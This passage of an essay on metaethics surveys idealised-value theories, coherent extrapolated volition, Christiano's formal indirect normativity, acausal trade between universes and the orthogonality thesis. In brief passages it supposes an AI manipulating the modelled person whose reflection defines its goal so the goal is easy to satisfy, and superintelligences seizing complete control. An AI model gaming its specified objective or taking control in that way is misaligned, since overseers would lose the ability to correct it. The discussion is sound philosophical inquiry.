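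Eklund finds a different use for expressivism. Once the hospital's managers know that they ought to buy A and ought* to buy B, they still have to decide what to do. Perhaps they have only a decision to make, and no further fact to learn. That would explain why the matter seems open even when they know all the facts, without supposing that reality favours either treatment. Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg hold views like this. Eklund was agnostic about ardent realism in his book, but he now doubts there is any reasonable way to save it, and says his own view may be that the supposed further question is "a chimera".

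### The fact that the search would need

In the universe of four switches, a concept of what ought to be the case picks out a set of acceptable worlds. There are 2<sup>16</sup> − 1, or 65,535, such sets if at least one world has to be acceptable. The ideal search could list them all and record how many words each takes to describe, which creatures would come to use it, and whether it corresponds to an elite property. The list would include our "ought" and every possible "ought*".

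To show that one of these concepts is privileged, the search would have to find a fact that favours it over its rivals, bears on what to do, and has no matching fact that favours a rival in the same way. Eliteness might favour one concept, but it doesn't clearly bear on what to do. The fact that we ought to use one concept does bear on what to do, but it is matched by the equally true fact that we ought* to use a rival.

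Theists have given the clearest account of what fact could make one set of values privileged, because a search could in principle find out whether God exists and what God prefers. But Lau points out that God's choice of our concepts would matter only if we already thought that God's choices give us reasons. McPherson describes what the privileging fact would do, but not what it is. None of the proposals includes a way for a neutral searcher to recognise the fact on finding it.

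Lau doesn't conclude that ardent realism is false. He thinks that every argument has to start somewhere, and that there may be no neutral way to persuade someone who rejects a basic rule of logic either. A realist can therefore reasonably keep believing that our concepts are privileged, he thinks, even if she can't explain why, provided that those concepts work well and have a respectable origin. He accepts that we would have to use our own concepts to judge which origins are respectable. The Others could use theirs to defend "ought*" in the same way. Such a realist may be right, but the ideal search gives her no new reason to think so.

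## Whether unlimited reflection would lead everyone to the same values

No fact about the world that a search could find clearly marks one set of values as privileged. Many philosophers who expected this look for a standard in the people who hold values instead. They think that what is good depends on people's idealised values, which are the values they would hold after unlimited reflection. A machine with unlimited computation could do this reflection for everyone. If everyone ended up with the same values, there would be a single ranking of outcomes, even though it came from us.

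### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly at once, has no stake in the matter and no special feelings for anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The theory needs the last condition because an observer with no desires or feelings wouldn't approve of anything. But if people can be normal in different ways, two ideal observers might disagree.

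Later theories replaced the impartial observer with a better-informed version of the person concerned. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. A man's hatred of all dogs might fail this test if he hates them because one bit him as a child. Peter Railton's naturalist theory, discussed earlier, also appeals to a better-informed self. In his example, a man who feels ill on a trip abroad craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

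Brandt and Railton can allow that different people have different idealised values. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994), however, that people have a reason to do something only if all fully rational agents would converge on wanting them to do it in their circumstances. Fully rational agents have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they have revised their desires until these fit together as well as possible. Smith was hopeful about convergence because moral argument has often produced agreement, and because people who go on disagreeing often rely on an authority or haven't reflected much. But he accepted that if fully rational agents would not converge, then on his theory there are no moral reasons at all.

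### One viewpoint for every life

David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may be impossible for a single person to have. Suppose a woman wants to know whether she would be better off as a nun or as a nightclub singer. Descriptions of the two lives leave out what it is like to live them, so her fully informed self has to live both. But part of being that nun is never having sung in a nightclub. She can't experience the convent as the nun would if she remembers the other life, and she can't compare the two if she forgets it. She could live each life without memories of the other and get all the memories back at the end, but it isn't clear that she would then judge either life fairly.

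Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what we can appreciate depends on our character. A timid person and a bold one experience the same storm at sea differently, and nobody can be thoroughly timid and thoroughly bold at once. A mind that somehow took in every life would have to be so unlike the woman that she could reasonably ask why its preferences should count as hers. Sobel suggested that such a mind might even see her life as we see life after severe brain damage, and wish for her sake that her life would end.

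Unlimited memory doesn't help much, because even if the machine stored a perfect recording of every possible life, someone would still have to compare them, and the machine's owner would have to decide what kind of person that should be. The objection is weaker against modest improvements. The woman can learn a lot from a month in a convent without knowing what it's like to be everyone, but she can't assume that such improvements lead to a definite endpoint.

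### Coherent people with terrible values

Even if idealisation works, it may leave some people's values as bad as they were. In 2009 Sharon Street discussed an "ideally coherent Caligula", who mainly wants to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and none of his other desires conflicts with his cruelty. Street thinks that reasons depend on what a person already values, so she accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people, though everybody else would still have good reason to stop him. She adds that he would be much stranger than any real tyrant, since real tyrants also want things like love and respect, and might change if they reflected on those desires.

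A demand for coherence does count against some odd preferences. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures except when they fall on future Tuesdays. In one version, his preferences change at midnight, and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's point that this man's earlier and later selves would have conflicting preferences. Caligula has no such conflict. If he is possible, Smith's fully rational agents don't all converge, and to rule him out we would have to show that cruelty is irrational. Adding "and cares about others" to the definition of rationality would assume the conclusion.

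### Morality as a computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, argued in 2008, by contrast, that a moral conclusion can be implicit in what a person already knows but take time to work out. In his example, someone sees a slave being whipped and thinks nothing of it, then goes home, imagines being the slave and concludes that slavery is wrong, without having seen anything new. Yudkowsky compares this to seeing a rectangle of pebbles, 19 by 103, and later working out that it contains 1,957 pebbles without looking at it again.

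On this view, human brains are built to work on a particular question, and "right" refers to its answer. The question is an idealised computation that unfolds from human starting points. This explains how people can make moral mistakes, much as a calculator hit by a cosmic ray might display a wrong answer, and how they can agree after thinking separately, as two working calculators do. If someone rewired our brains so that we approved of murder, we would be working on a different question, and murder would still be wrong in our present sense. An alien that never shared our starting points would also be working on a different question.

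Readers objected at the time that physical facts about a brain don't seem to determine which idealised computation it is carrying out. We can describe the calculator that displays 1959 as a faulty multiplier, or as a faultless device for multiplying and then adding two. We can choose between these descriptions by asking what the engineer intended, but no engineer designed human morality. As with inferring values from behaviour, the same record fits more than one account of what counts as an error. Another reader pointed out that if most of our calculators added ten to every product, we could discover the error by counting pebbles, but we have no such independent check on our moral judgments.

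One reply is that two people are working on the same question if the one who is mistaken would accept the correction once someone explained it. But suppose Bob would accept whichever of several incompatible corrections he heard first, and would then stick to it whatever anyone said. The reply doesn't determine which correction answers Bob's original question.

### Extrapolating humanity

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would first predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act on the wishes people shared in these predictions, and hold back where their extrapolated wishes conflicted or were hard to predict.

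The proposal doesn't require everyone to end up with the same values. Suppose that, of ten people, six would come to prefer a world devoted to music, four would prefer one devoted to science, and all ten would want to prevent torture. The AI could then prevent torture without favoring music or science. This policy may be sensible, but it wouldn't produce a complete ranking unless people agreed about much more. The proposal also doesn't specify how long people should reflect, who should count, or how much agreement is enough.

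### A person with an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky's proposal is an example of what Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to, say, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the idea as a formula for one person:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

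The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected U. All the difficulty is in the words after the equals sign. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace them with mathematics. In outline, the construction goes like this:

1. Choose a real person and collect detailed data on how their brain responds to what they see and hear.
2. Use the data to pick out a mathematical model of that brain.
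3. Define an imaginary setting, also in mathematical terms, in which the modelled person has a computer that can run any program, and as much time as they like. They can study philosophy, consult copies of themselves or simulate a whole society of advisers.
4. When the person is satisfied, they output a utility function.
5. Instruct the AI to maximise that function.

For the universe of four switches, the output would be a list of 16 scores. The definition works even if nobody runs the process, just as "the googolth digit of π" refers to a digit that nobody has calculated. The ideal search could compute the output, but a real AI would have to guess it from the evidence it had.

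The construction assumes no particular theory of ethics, because the modelled person can work on ethics too. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to the second step. Any model of a brain is wrong in some respects, so we need to know what makes one good enough. We can compare a model's predictions with what the person does in simple situations, but nobody can check what the person would conclude after a million years of reflection. Two models could agree on every available test and still diverge within the first century.

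A participant in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a 2012 discussion of the proposal, notes that the process would probably output just a number, which the AI would try to control. A worry raised in reply is that the AI might influence the imaginary person. The AI could not cause them to do anything, but if they worked out how it would behave and took that into account, its choice of behaviour would affect their answer. The AI might then lead them to a definition that was easy to satisfy.

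If both difficulties could be solved, the process would show what one person would value after one kind of reflection. To learn whether everyone would agree, the machine would have to run the process for everybody. Even then, someone could object to the setting in which people reflected, since some might think better in a community, for example, or with a deadline.

### No neutral way to choose a procedure

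Joe Carlsmith had leaned towards the view that idealised values determine what is good for each of us, but he came to think this view relies too heavily on idealisation. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of light among tiny mirrors, which compute something the present Joe has no concepts for. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe might be right about what Joe should value, or his values might have become alien to Joe's. Joe would agree with him after becoming him in either case, so that agreement doesn't show which is true.

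A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. We could say that the book reveals an attractive way of life, or that it's subtle brainwashing. If there were an independent truth about egoism, we could ask whether the book leads people towards it. More generally, David Enoch argued in 2005 that we trust someone with a good watch to tell us the time because there is a fact about the time for the watch to match. Someone who thinks that idealised attitudes create the facts about value can't recommend a procedure for idealising them on the grounds that it's accurate.

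Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure:

- **Ignore the person's attitudes.** Full information is the most plausible neutral requirement, since a person who has it has nothing more to learn from the world. But if knowing some of the facts doesn't tell people what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't either. Requirements such as empathy, calm or consistency already favour some values over others.
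- **Use the person's actual attitudes.** People may disagree with themselves about how they want to reflect. They can also be wrong about it, for example by choosing to lock in their present beliefs before they have learned much. It is also unclear why a wish to be less cruel should overrule a cruel desire, when both are just desires.
- **Use the person's idealised attitudes.** This is circular, because we need to know how to idealise them. We could require that the procedure approve of itself in the end, but too many procedures would pass. Somebody brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well be glad of it.

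Adding more checks doesn't help. If ten copies of Joe have thought about a step for a thousand years, we can still ask why not a hundred copies for a million years, with more copies to check their work. In a dialogue by Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, engineers try to build an AI that is as cautious as possible about philosophy. The AI reaches no interesting conclusion until they let it commit to some assumptions that expert philosophers dispute.

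Carlsmith concludes that a person's idealised selves are better thought of as advisers than as authorities. When a friend worried that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. Alex Horne, responding to the problem of too many ideal selves, similarly argues that the actual self is completely free to choose which of them to give authority to. This sounds right as a description of what people can do, but if nothing constrains the choice, we have no reason to expect different people to make the same one.

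### Two arguments in two orders

A small model shows how two people with the same starting values and the same information can end up far apart. Nadia thinks that joy and knowledge are the only goods, and gives each a weight of 0.5. She ranks (6, 6) highest among the worlds (9, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 9), where the first number is joy and the second is knowledge. She then reads two essays, one arguing for a weight of 0.9 on joy and the other for 0.1. If an essay's recommendation differs from her current weight on joy by more than 0.5, she finds it absurd and ignores it. Otherwise she moves her weight halfway towards it.

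If Nadia reads the joy essay first, she moves to 0.7. The knowledge essay, at 0.1, is now 0.6 away, so she dismisses it. If she reads the knowledge essay first, she moves to 0.3 and dismisses the joy essay for the same reason. Rereading widens the gap, because each time she moves closer to the essay she already agrees with.

Perhaps Nadia shouldn't dismiss anything. But if she keeps rereading the two essays in turn, each time moving halfway toward that essay's recommendation, her weight never settles and ends up alternating between about 0.63 after the joy essay and 0.37 after the other. She could instead average her original weight with both recommendations, which gives 0.5 whichever essay she reads first.

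| How Nadia responds | Essay read first | Final weight on joy | Her best world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores distant views | Joy | Approaches 0.9 | (9, 1) |
| Ignores distant views | Knowledge | Approaches 0.1 | (1, 9) |
| Always moves halfway | Either | Swings between 0.37 and 0.63 | Keeps changing |
| Averages all three | Either | 0.5 | (6, 6) |

Nadia makes no factual mistakes in any row, and she knows both essays by heart. Averaging avoids the effect of order, but it's a choice of procedure like the others, and a third essay in favour of joy would shift the result even if it only repeated the first. Real people are more complicated than Nadia, but friends do sometimes read the same books and draw opposite lessons, as in the first two rows.

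### The case for convergence

None of this proves that reflection would lead people to different values. Perhaps most reasonable procedures lead to nearly the same values. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and adds that even partial agreement would be useful. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves wants to spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about other things.

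Much moral disagreement also comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that advanced AI could settle many such disputes and point out plain errors in reasoning. Such AI could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

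There is also some historical support for convergence. Gloor points to Jeremy Bentham, who by the early nineteenth century had called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, the decriminalisation of homosexual acts and legal protection for animals. Bentham seems to have reached by argument several conclusions that many others reached later, as we would expect if careful thinkers tend to converge. The evidence would be stronger if we had picked him before knowing which of his views would become popular.

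Forethought doubts that present agreement or past progress is strong evidence that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. Agreement about things like health and money may not last once people can design new kinds of beings. People may also agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

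People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so two people who agree today may not have had time to diverge. In the same way, two walkers who leave the same spot and whose directions differ by one degree will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly three kilometres apart after 160 kilometres.

Moral progress is hard to judge because modern people measure it by modern values. The spread of liberal values may be partly due to who won the world wars or to what suits an industrial economy. On some views, recent history is a decline. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would have over a billion people, which someone who wants to maximize total welfare might well think better. And some of the progress happened because mistreated groups protested, which chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do.

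### Free parameters

Forethought's main argument against convergence is that if moral realism is false, and what is good depends on how each person would choose to reflect, then ethics has many "free parameters" that nothing forces people to set in the same way. To converge, even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that no creature has yet had, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. People who aren't utilitarians have to settle further questions, such as how to trade one good against another and how quickly extra amounts of a good lose value.

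Suppose there are 20 such questions and two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They would agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time. One deep principle could determine many of the answers, though, which would make full agreement more likely. But if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, as Forethought argued earlier, a single disagreement could deprive each person of most of what they want.

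If moral realism is true, people are more likely to come to share the same beliefs. Forethought thinks the truth might still strike most people as alien, so they might not act on it. If moral beliefs always motivate, some people would avoid learning the truth, as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't have to motivate, people could learn it and carry on as before. Someone might suspect, for instance, that after endless reflection they would no longer see a good reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present. (Forethought puts more hope in bargains between people whose values differ.)

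People who are unsure whether reflection would lead everyone to the same values might still choose to defer to it. If it converges, they gain by deferring, and if it doesn't, no answer seems better than another, so they lose nothing. Gloor replies that this is true only of people who don't yet have firm values. Someone who already cares deeply about preventing suffering could lose that concern by following a procedure to a more or less arbitrary result, which would be a loss by the values she holds now.

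### What agreement would show

If the machine ran every human being through every reasonable procedure for reflection and they all ended up with the same values, Gloor would count that as strong evidence for a naturalist form of moral realism, though he doesn't expect it to happen. He doesn't understand what it could mean for a moral claim to be true if everyone would reject it even under the best conditions for thinking.

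If unlimited reflection led everyone to the same values, robust realists could still ask what explains the agreement. Humans agree that sugar is sweet, and a million more years of tasting wouldn't change that. But sugar tastes sweet to us because of the receptors on our tongues, and cats can't taste sweetness. Humans could similarly converge on the same values because they share a psychology, and those values would depend on that psychology however firmly everyone held them.

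A better test would include minds with very different starting points. Forethought suggests that readers who find moral realism confusing can ask instead whether aliens and AIs would converge with us, or only other humans. If creatures with nothing in common but their ability to reason all reached our values, realism would explain this better than shared psychology, but other explanations would remain. Carlsmith mentions a possible idea so infectious that it takes over every mind that learns enough, however hard the mind tries to avoid it. Those minds would all agree even if the idea were wrong.

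On Smith's theory, if every possible rational agent would want something, that alone gives people reason to pursue it, and there is no further fact for the agents to get wrong. This standard doesn't depend on what any particular person or species happens to want, though it still depends on what rational agents would want. A robust realist would say instead that the agents all want it because it is good.

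Finding that people don't converge wouldn't settle the matter either. It would refute Smith's claim about moral reasons and disappoint anyone hoping for a single set of idealised values. But a robust realist could still say that reflection had led some people to the truth and others away from it, though the procedures themselves wouldn't show who had reached it.

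## Norms that all possible minds might agree on

People who will never share the same values can still agree on rules. Neighbours with opposite tastes in music can agree on quiet after eleven without either changing their taste. Perhaps the privileged values are rules of this kind, which every possible reasoner would accept as a compromise. This could be true even if reflection didn't lead everyone to the same values and no outcome was best. But the bargain would have to include minds that can never meet, including any in other universes.

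### Bargaining without contact

Suppose Ada and Ben control resources in two universes that can't exchange signals. Ada cares only about how much joy there is, in any universe, and Ben cares only about knowledge. Ada's universe is already so joyful that her resources could add only 2 units of joy, but they could add 5 units of knowledge. Ben could add 2 units of knowledge to his universe or 5 units of joy.

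| | Ben adds knowledge | Ben adds joy |
|---|---|---|
| Ada adds joy | Ada 2, Ben 2 | Ada 7, Ben 0 |
| Ada adds knowledge | Ada 0, Ben 7 | Ada 5, Ben 5 |

Whatever Ben does, Ada gets 2 more units by adding joy, and the same is true for Ben. If both therefore add joy, they get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each. People on Earth avoid such outcomes with contracts or threats of retaliation, which Ada and Ben can't use.

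They could still escape if each had an accurate model of the other's mind. Each could then adopt the policy of helping if and only if it predicts that the other would help. Cooperation of this kind, in which nothing passes between the universes, is called acausal trade.

Ada and Ben may not even need detailed models if they think alike, because Ada can then treat her own choice as evidence about Ben's. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a condition for when helping pays:

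benefit to the other > benefit to oneself / [P(other helps | I help) − P(other helps | I don't)]

If there is an 80% chance that Ben chooses as Ada does, the right-hand side is 2/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 3.3. This is less than 5, so she should help. If the chance is 60%, the right-hand side is 10, so she shouldn't. The break-even point is 70%.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They think Ada should consider only what her choice causes, and it causes nothing in Ben's universe. She should therefore add joy even if Ben is an exact copy of her except for his goal. Oesterheld concedes that no experiment could settle the dispute, because if two copies cooperate and both do well, a causal decision theorist will say that each would have done even better by defecting.

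### A pact across all universes

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, extended acausal trade to everything that exists. He published the post on April Fools' Day, and it is partly a joke, but the argument has clear steps:

1. Every universe that mathematics can consistently describe exists, an idea that comes from Tegmark. Simpler universes exist "more", in some sense.
2. In each universe, life arises and eventually builds a superintelligence, which takes complete control.
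3. A superintelligence can't affect other universes, but it can work out what they contain, including other superintelligences.
4. Superintelligences can therefore trade acausally. One that wants paperclips might spare a young civilisation in its own universe, in exchange for paperclips made from an uninhabited star in another.
5. Merging values is more efficient than arranging every trade. Two AIs with a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war could both adopt a 60–40 mixture of their goals. Across all universes, every superintelligence would adopt an average of everyone's values.
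6. The powerful might give the weak more than their strength could win, because they would want the same treatment if they had been weak.
7. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians think morality requires.

Step 6 relies on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a fair coin and will give you $1,000,000 on tails, but only if you would have handed over $5 on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth $499,997.50 on average (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5). Anyone designing an AI would therefore want it to pay. Alexander thinks a powerful superintelligence might treat its own strength as the result of a similar toss.

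Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that the trades are impossible because a perfect simulation of a universe would itself be a real universe, and if real universes can't communicate, a superintelligence couldn't look inside its own simulation. This seems to confuse reading a simulation with communicating with the universe it simulates. A machine that reads its own simulation receives no signal from the distant universe, just as an astronomer receives no signal from a planet by calculating its future position.

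Heinen has a better point about imperfect simulations, which would drift further from the original as small errors accumulated. But Ada only has to predict whether Ben will help, not everything that happens in his universe, and she doesn't have to be right every time.

### Finding norms by argument

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, thinks simulation is the wrong tool, because if Ada and Ben each simulate the other, the simulations never end. He recommends arguments instead, and cites a short result called Payor's lemma.

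To apply it here, let x be the statement "Ada and Ben both help", and let □x mean "x is provable". Ada and Ben each commit to helping if they can prove □x → x, which says that if there is a proof that both help, then both help. Each also knows about the other's commitment. They can then reason as follows:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true too, because an "if–then" statement with a true second half is true.
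2. So anyone with a proof of x could extend it to a proof of □x → x.
3. Because of the commitments, if □x → x is provable, then both help, which makes x true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if x is provable, x is true. That is □x → x.
5. Since steps 1 to 4 prove □x → x, it is provable.
6. By step 3, both help.

The proof avoids the regress without anyone simulating anyone else. But it would work just as well if x were "Ada and Ben both blow up a planet", as long as both had made the matching commitment. The lemma therefore explains how distant minds could settle on a norm, but not which one they would settle on.

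Critch's proposal for what the norms would contain is more modest than Alexander's pact. He thinks deals with particular civilisations matter less than working out what most civilisations would find agreeable, and that moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. A norm such as "get my consent before entering my home" seems more likely to be common across the cosmos than "copy this season's fashions".

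Critch offers examples of this rather than a full argument. The norm is plausible for creatures with bodies and neighbours, but a mind that filled an ocean and had never met anyone might have no concept of consent. He also doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey such norms.

### Many possible bargains

Ada and Ben are in such similar positions that 5 units each looks like the obvious deal. But if they can divide their resources, other deals would also leave both better off than no deal.

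| Terms | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 2 |
| Both give everything | 5 | 5 |
| Ada gives half, Ben gives everything | 6 | 2.5 |
| Ada gives everything, Ben gives half | 2.5 | 6 |

If Ada is sure that Ben will refuse anything except the last deal, she should accept it, because 2.5 is more than 2. Ben would accept the third deal for the same reason. Each deal is therefore stable once both of them expect it. If each holds out for their own favourite, they end up with no deal, and they can't talk it over.

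Oesterheld proposes that everyone in such a position should maximise the same weighted sum of all the parties' utility functions. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, roughly, a compromise must be a weighted sum if it never goes against a unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. We can't just add up the utilities, because the result would depend on the units, as it did when we weighed joy against knowledge.

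If we rescaled everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to agree. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every party the same gain from the compromise, though he says working out how to measure this needs more research. The millionaire could accept those terms, but she would stay as far ahead of the beggar as before, so the result would fall far short of the impartial concern for everyone that Alexander's pact was supposed to produce.

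### Whose wishes count, and for how much

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) discusses norms that the most powerful beings in the cosmos might share. He mentions several ways such norms could weigh different wishes, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy.

Suppose there are four civilisations. The first has 90 billion people who want joy, and it has 10% of the energy. The second and third each have 5 billion people who want knowledge, and together they have 20% of the energy. The fourth is a single mind that wants staircases, and it has the other 70%.

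| Votes go to | Joy | Knowledge | Staircases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 90% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Civilisations | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Joules | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Each method ranks a different goal first. An ideal search could list every possible mind, but the list wouldn't determine how to count them. If there are infinitely many minds of each kind, even the percentages depend on the order in which we count them. Alexander's suggestion that simpler universes exist "more" would give us weights, but these would depend on the language we used to measure simplicity, as the choice of the simplest scoring rule did.

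In an online exchange about moral truth, one participant argued that no one would need to choose how much weight to give each kind of mind. On this view, social species build most superintelligences and tend to have moral systems rooted in habits such as returning favours. AIs that escaped their makers' intentions would have such varied goals that the goals would mostly cancel out. This would leave something close to a single utility function, which every sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt. Another participant replied that the range of possible minds doesn't constrain morality nearly enough for this. Every kind of mind would have infinite weight, and at most there would be local pockets of shared morality.

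The objection seems right about a single code. Varied goals don't necessarily cancel out. A wish for more paperclips cancels against an equally strong wish for fewer, but a wish for thumbtacks only competes with the first for metal. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a wiki page of comments on Alexander's post, adds that if most civilisations fail to give their AIs the values they intended, the pact will include those unintended values, and its law may look alien to us.

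Some narrower norms could still hold under most ways of counting. If Ada and Ben maximise a weighted sum of joy and knowledge, they should help each other whenever the weight on joy is between about 0.29 and 0.71. So minds that disagree about the exact weights might still agree on a rule such as "help others when you give up little and they benefit a lot".

### Who would stay out

A pact of all possible minds also needs all of them to join. Issawiki points out that an AI that starts with causal decision theory might never turn itself into one that trades with other universes. Other minds couldn't influence it, so they would have no reason to care what it wanted. Step 6 of Alexander's argument requires even more, because the powerful must honour a bargain they would have made before they knew they were powerful. It isn't clear what they are supposed to imagine not knowing. Some superintelligences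 might have values so complicated that they would have been weak in any universe, and the strong could fairly say they were never at risk of being one of them.

Some minds have nothing to gain from trade. Ben can do nothing for an agent who cares only about her own universe. If Ben wanted as little joy as possible, everything Ada gained would be a loss to him, so they would have nothing to trade. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes advanced civilisations that might hide from others, hibernate until the universe cools or take no interest in anyone else. It also questions whether radically different minds would reason similarly enough for one mind's choices to be evidence about another's.

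Current language models provide a little evidence about this. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports a test of whether written instructions could steer models towards cosmic norms in 30 scenarios, mostly with three runs each. Google's Gemini was easy to steer, but Anthropic's models tended to return to local human interests and OpenAI's to reducing suffering. The test is small, and companies train their models to have particular values, so it is weak evidence about ideal reasoners. Still, the models differed even though systems that have learned from much the same human writing are about the easiest case for agreement.

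### Objective or only prudent

There could be an objective fact about what a particular group of bargainers would agree to, just as there is about the best move in a chess position, and Ada could be wrong about it. But the agreement gives her a reason to comply only if she wants something the others can provide, or already cares about cooperating with them. That makes the norm prudent for her, whereas a norm that was true for every reasoner would also apply to minds that stayed out of the agreement.

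Prudent agreements can be horrible for outsiders. In one of Oesterheld's examples, 20 sadists who think alike can each either take 5 hours of torturing a slave or give each of the other sadists 2 hours. The torture totals 100 hours if they all take and 760 if they all give. The logic of acausal cooperation implies that they should all give, and they would all be glad of it. Alexander could say that the slaves belong in the bargain too, but they have nothing to offer, and including them because their suffering matters relies on a moral view that the bargain was supposed to provide.

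Bostrom thinks we could have moral as well as prudential reasons to respect cosmic norms, and he distinguishes three kinds:

- **Constitutive.** Moral truths might consist in facts about such norms, or about an idealised version of them. Some constructivists could accept this, but a robust realist would say that the norms themselves could be wrong.
- **Derivative.** If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open. This depends on a principle about consideration for others, which the agreement doesn't create.
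- **Epistemic.** Even if morality is independent of what anyone agrees to, superintelligences may know more about it than we do. But if they reached their norms by bargaining, the norms show what they were willing to settle for, which may not be what any of them believes. Two diners who split a disputed bill in half haven't found out who ate what.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that shared norms could work like objective moral facts even if moral anti-realism is true. It also distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. If the most powerful civilisations don't need anyone's cooperation, their rules may be a form of domination, and we would have a prudential reason to obey them but a weaker moral one.

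If we learned that there was only one universe and that nobody else lived in it, the acausal reasons for being kind to someone who could never repay us would disappear. Anyone who thinks torturing that person would still be wrong, and for the same reason as before, doesn't believe that a bargain between possible minds made it wrong.

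## Whether an AI could find moral truth and would act on it

Suppose that torturing someone who can never repay us is wrong, whatever any group of minds would agree to. Some people find this thought reassuring when they consider artificial intelligence, because they expect a machine much cleverer than us to discover such truths and live by them. They are relying on three premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
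2. A sufficiently intelligent AI could find them.
3. An AI that found them would act on them.

A moral realist accepts the first premise but can reject either of the others.

### Any goal with any intelligence

In 2012 Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "intelligence" here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. There are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't represent a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

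The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. One reason to believe it is that AIXI plays to lose as skilfully as it plays to win. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if moral realism is true and every fully rational agent would care about morality. A machine might be superb at planning yet lack whatever part of rationality responds to moral facts.

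*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls this separation of intelligence from values unrealistic and points out that classical decision theory simply assumes it, by treating what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. The criticism is fair when the thesis is used to predict what real systems will want, since the same training shapes a system's knowledge and its aims. But it doesn't show that a highly intelligent agent couldn't have a silly goal.

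Yudkowsky illustrated the thesis in 2008 with a fable about a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a heap correct, and they have fought over it. The reader can see that they are trying, without knowing it, to make heaps of prime size, so a heap of 7 is correct and a heap of 8 is not. Some of them see no danger in building a machine cleverer than themselves, because they are sure that anything that clever would know not to make a heap of 8.

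The machine would identify the heaps the sorters call correct, and it could state the rule they never managed to state. But it wouldn't start making prime heaps unless that was already one of its goals. There are truths about prime numbers and the machine can find them, so only the third premise fails. Yudkowsky suggests that we make the sorters' mistake when we expect a clever machine to share our morality.

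A realist can reply that moral truths are supposed to give every agent a reason to act, whereas nobody thinks prime numbers give everyone a reason to stack pebbles. The fable illustrates how an agent could know a truth without being moved by it, but it can't show that moral truths are like this.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays provides an argument on the other side:

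1. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that the days of the week are only a convention.
2. He is irrational, although he has no false beliefs and is good at getting what he wants.
3. So an aim can be irrational in itself.
4. Turning everything into paperclips, at the cost of everyone's happiness, is at least as senseless an aim.
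5. A sufficiently rational mind would drop senseless aims.
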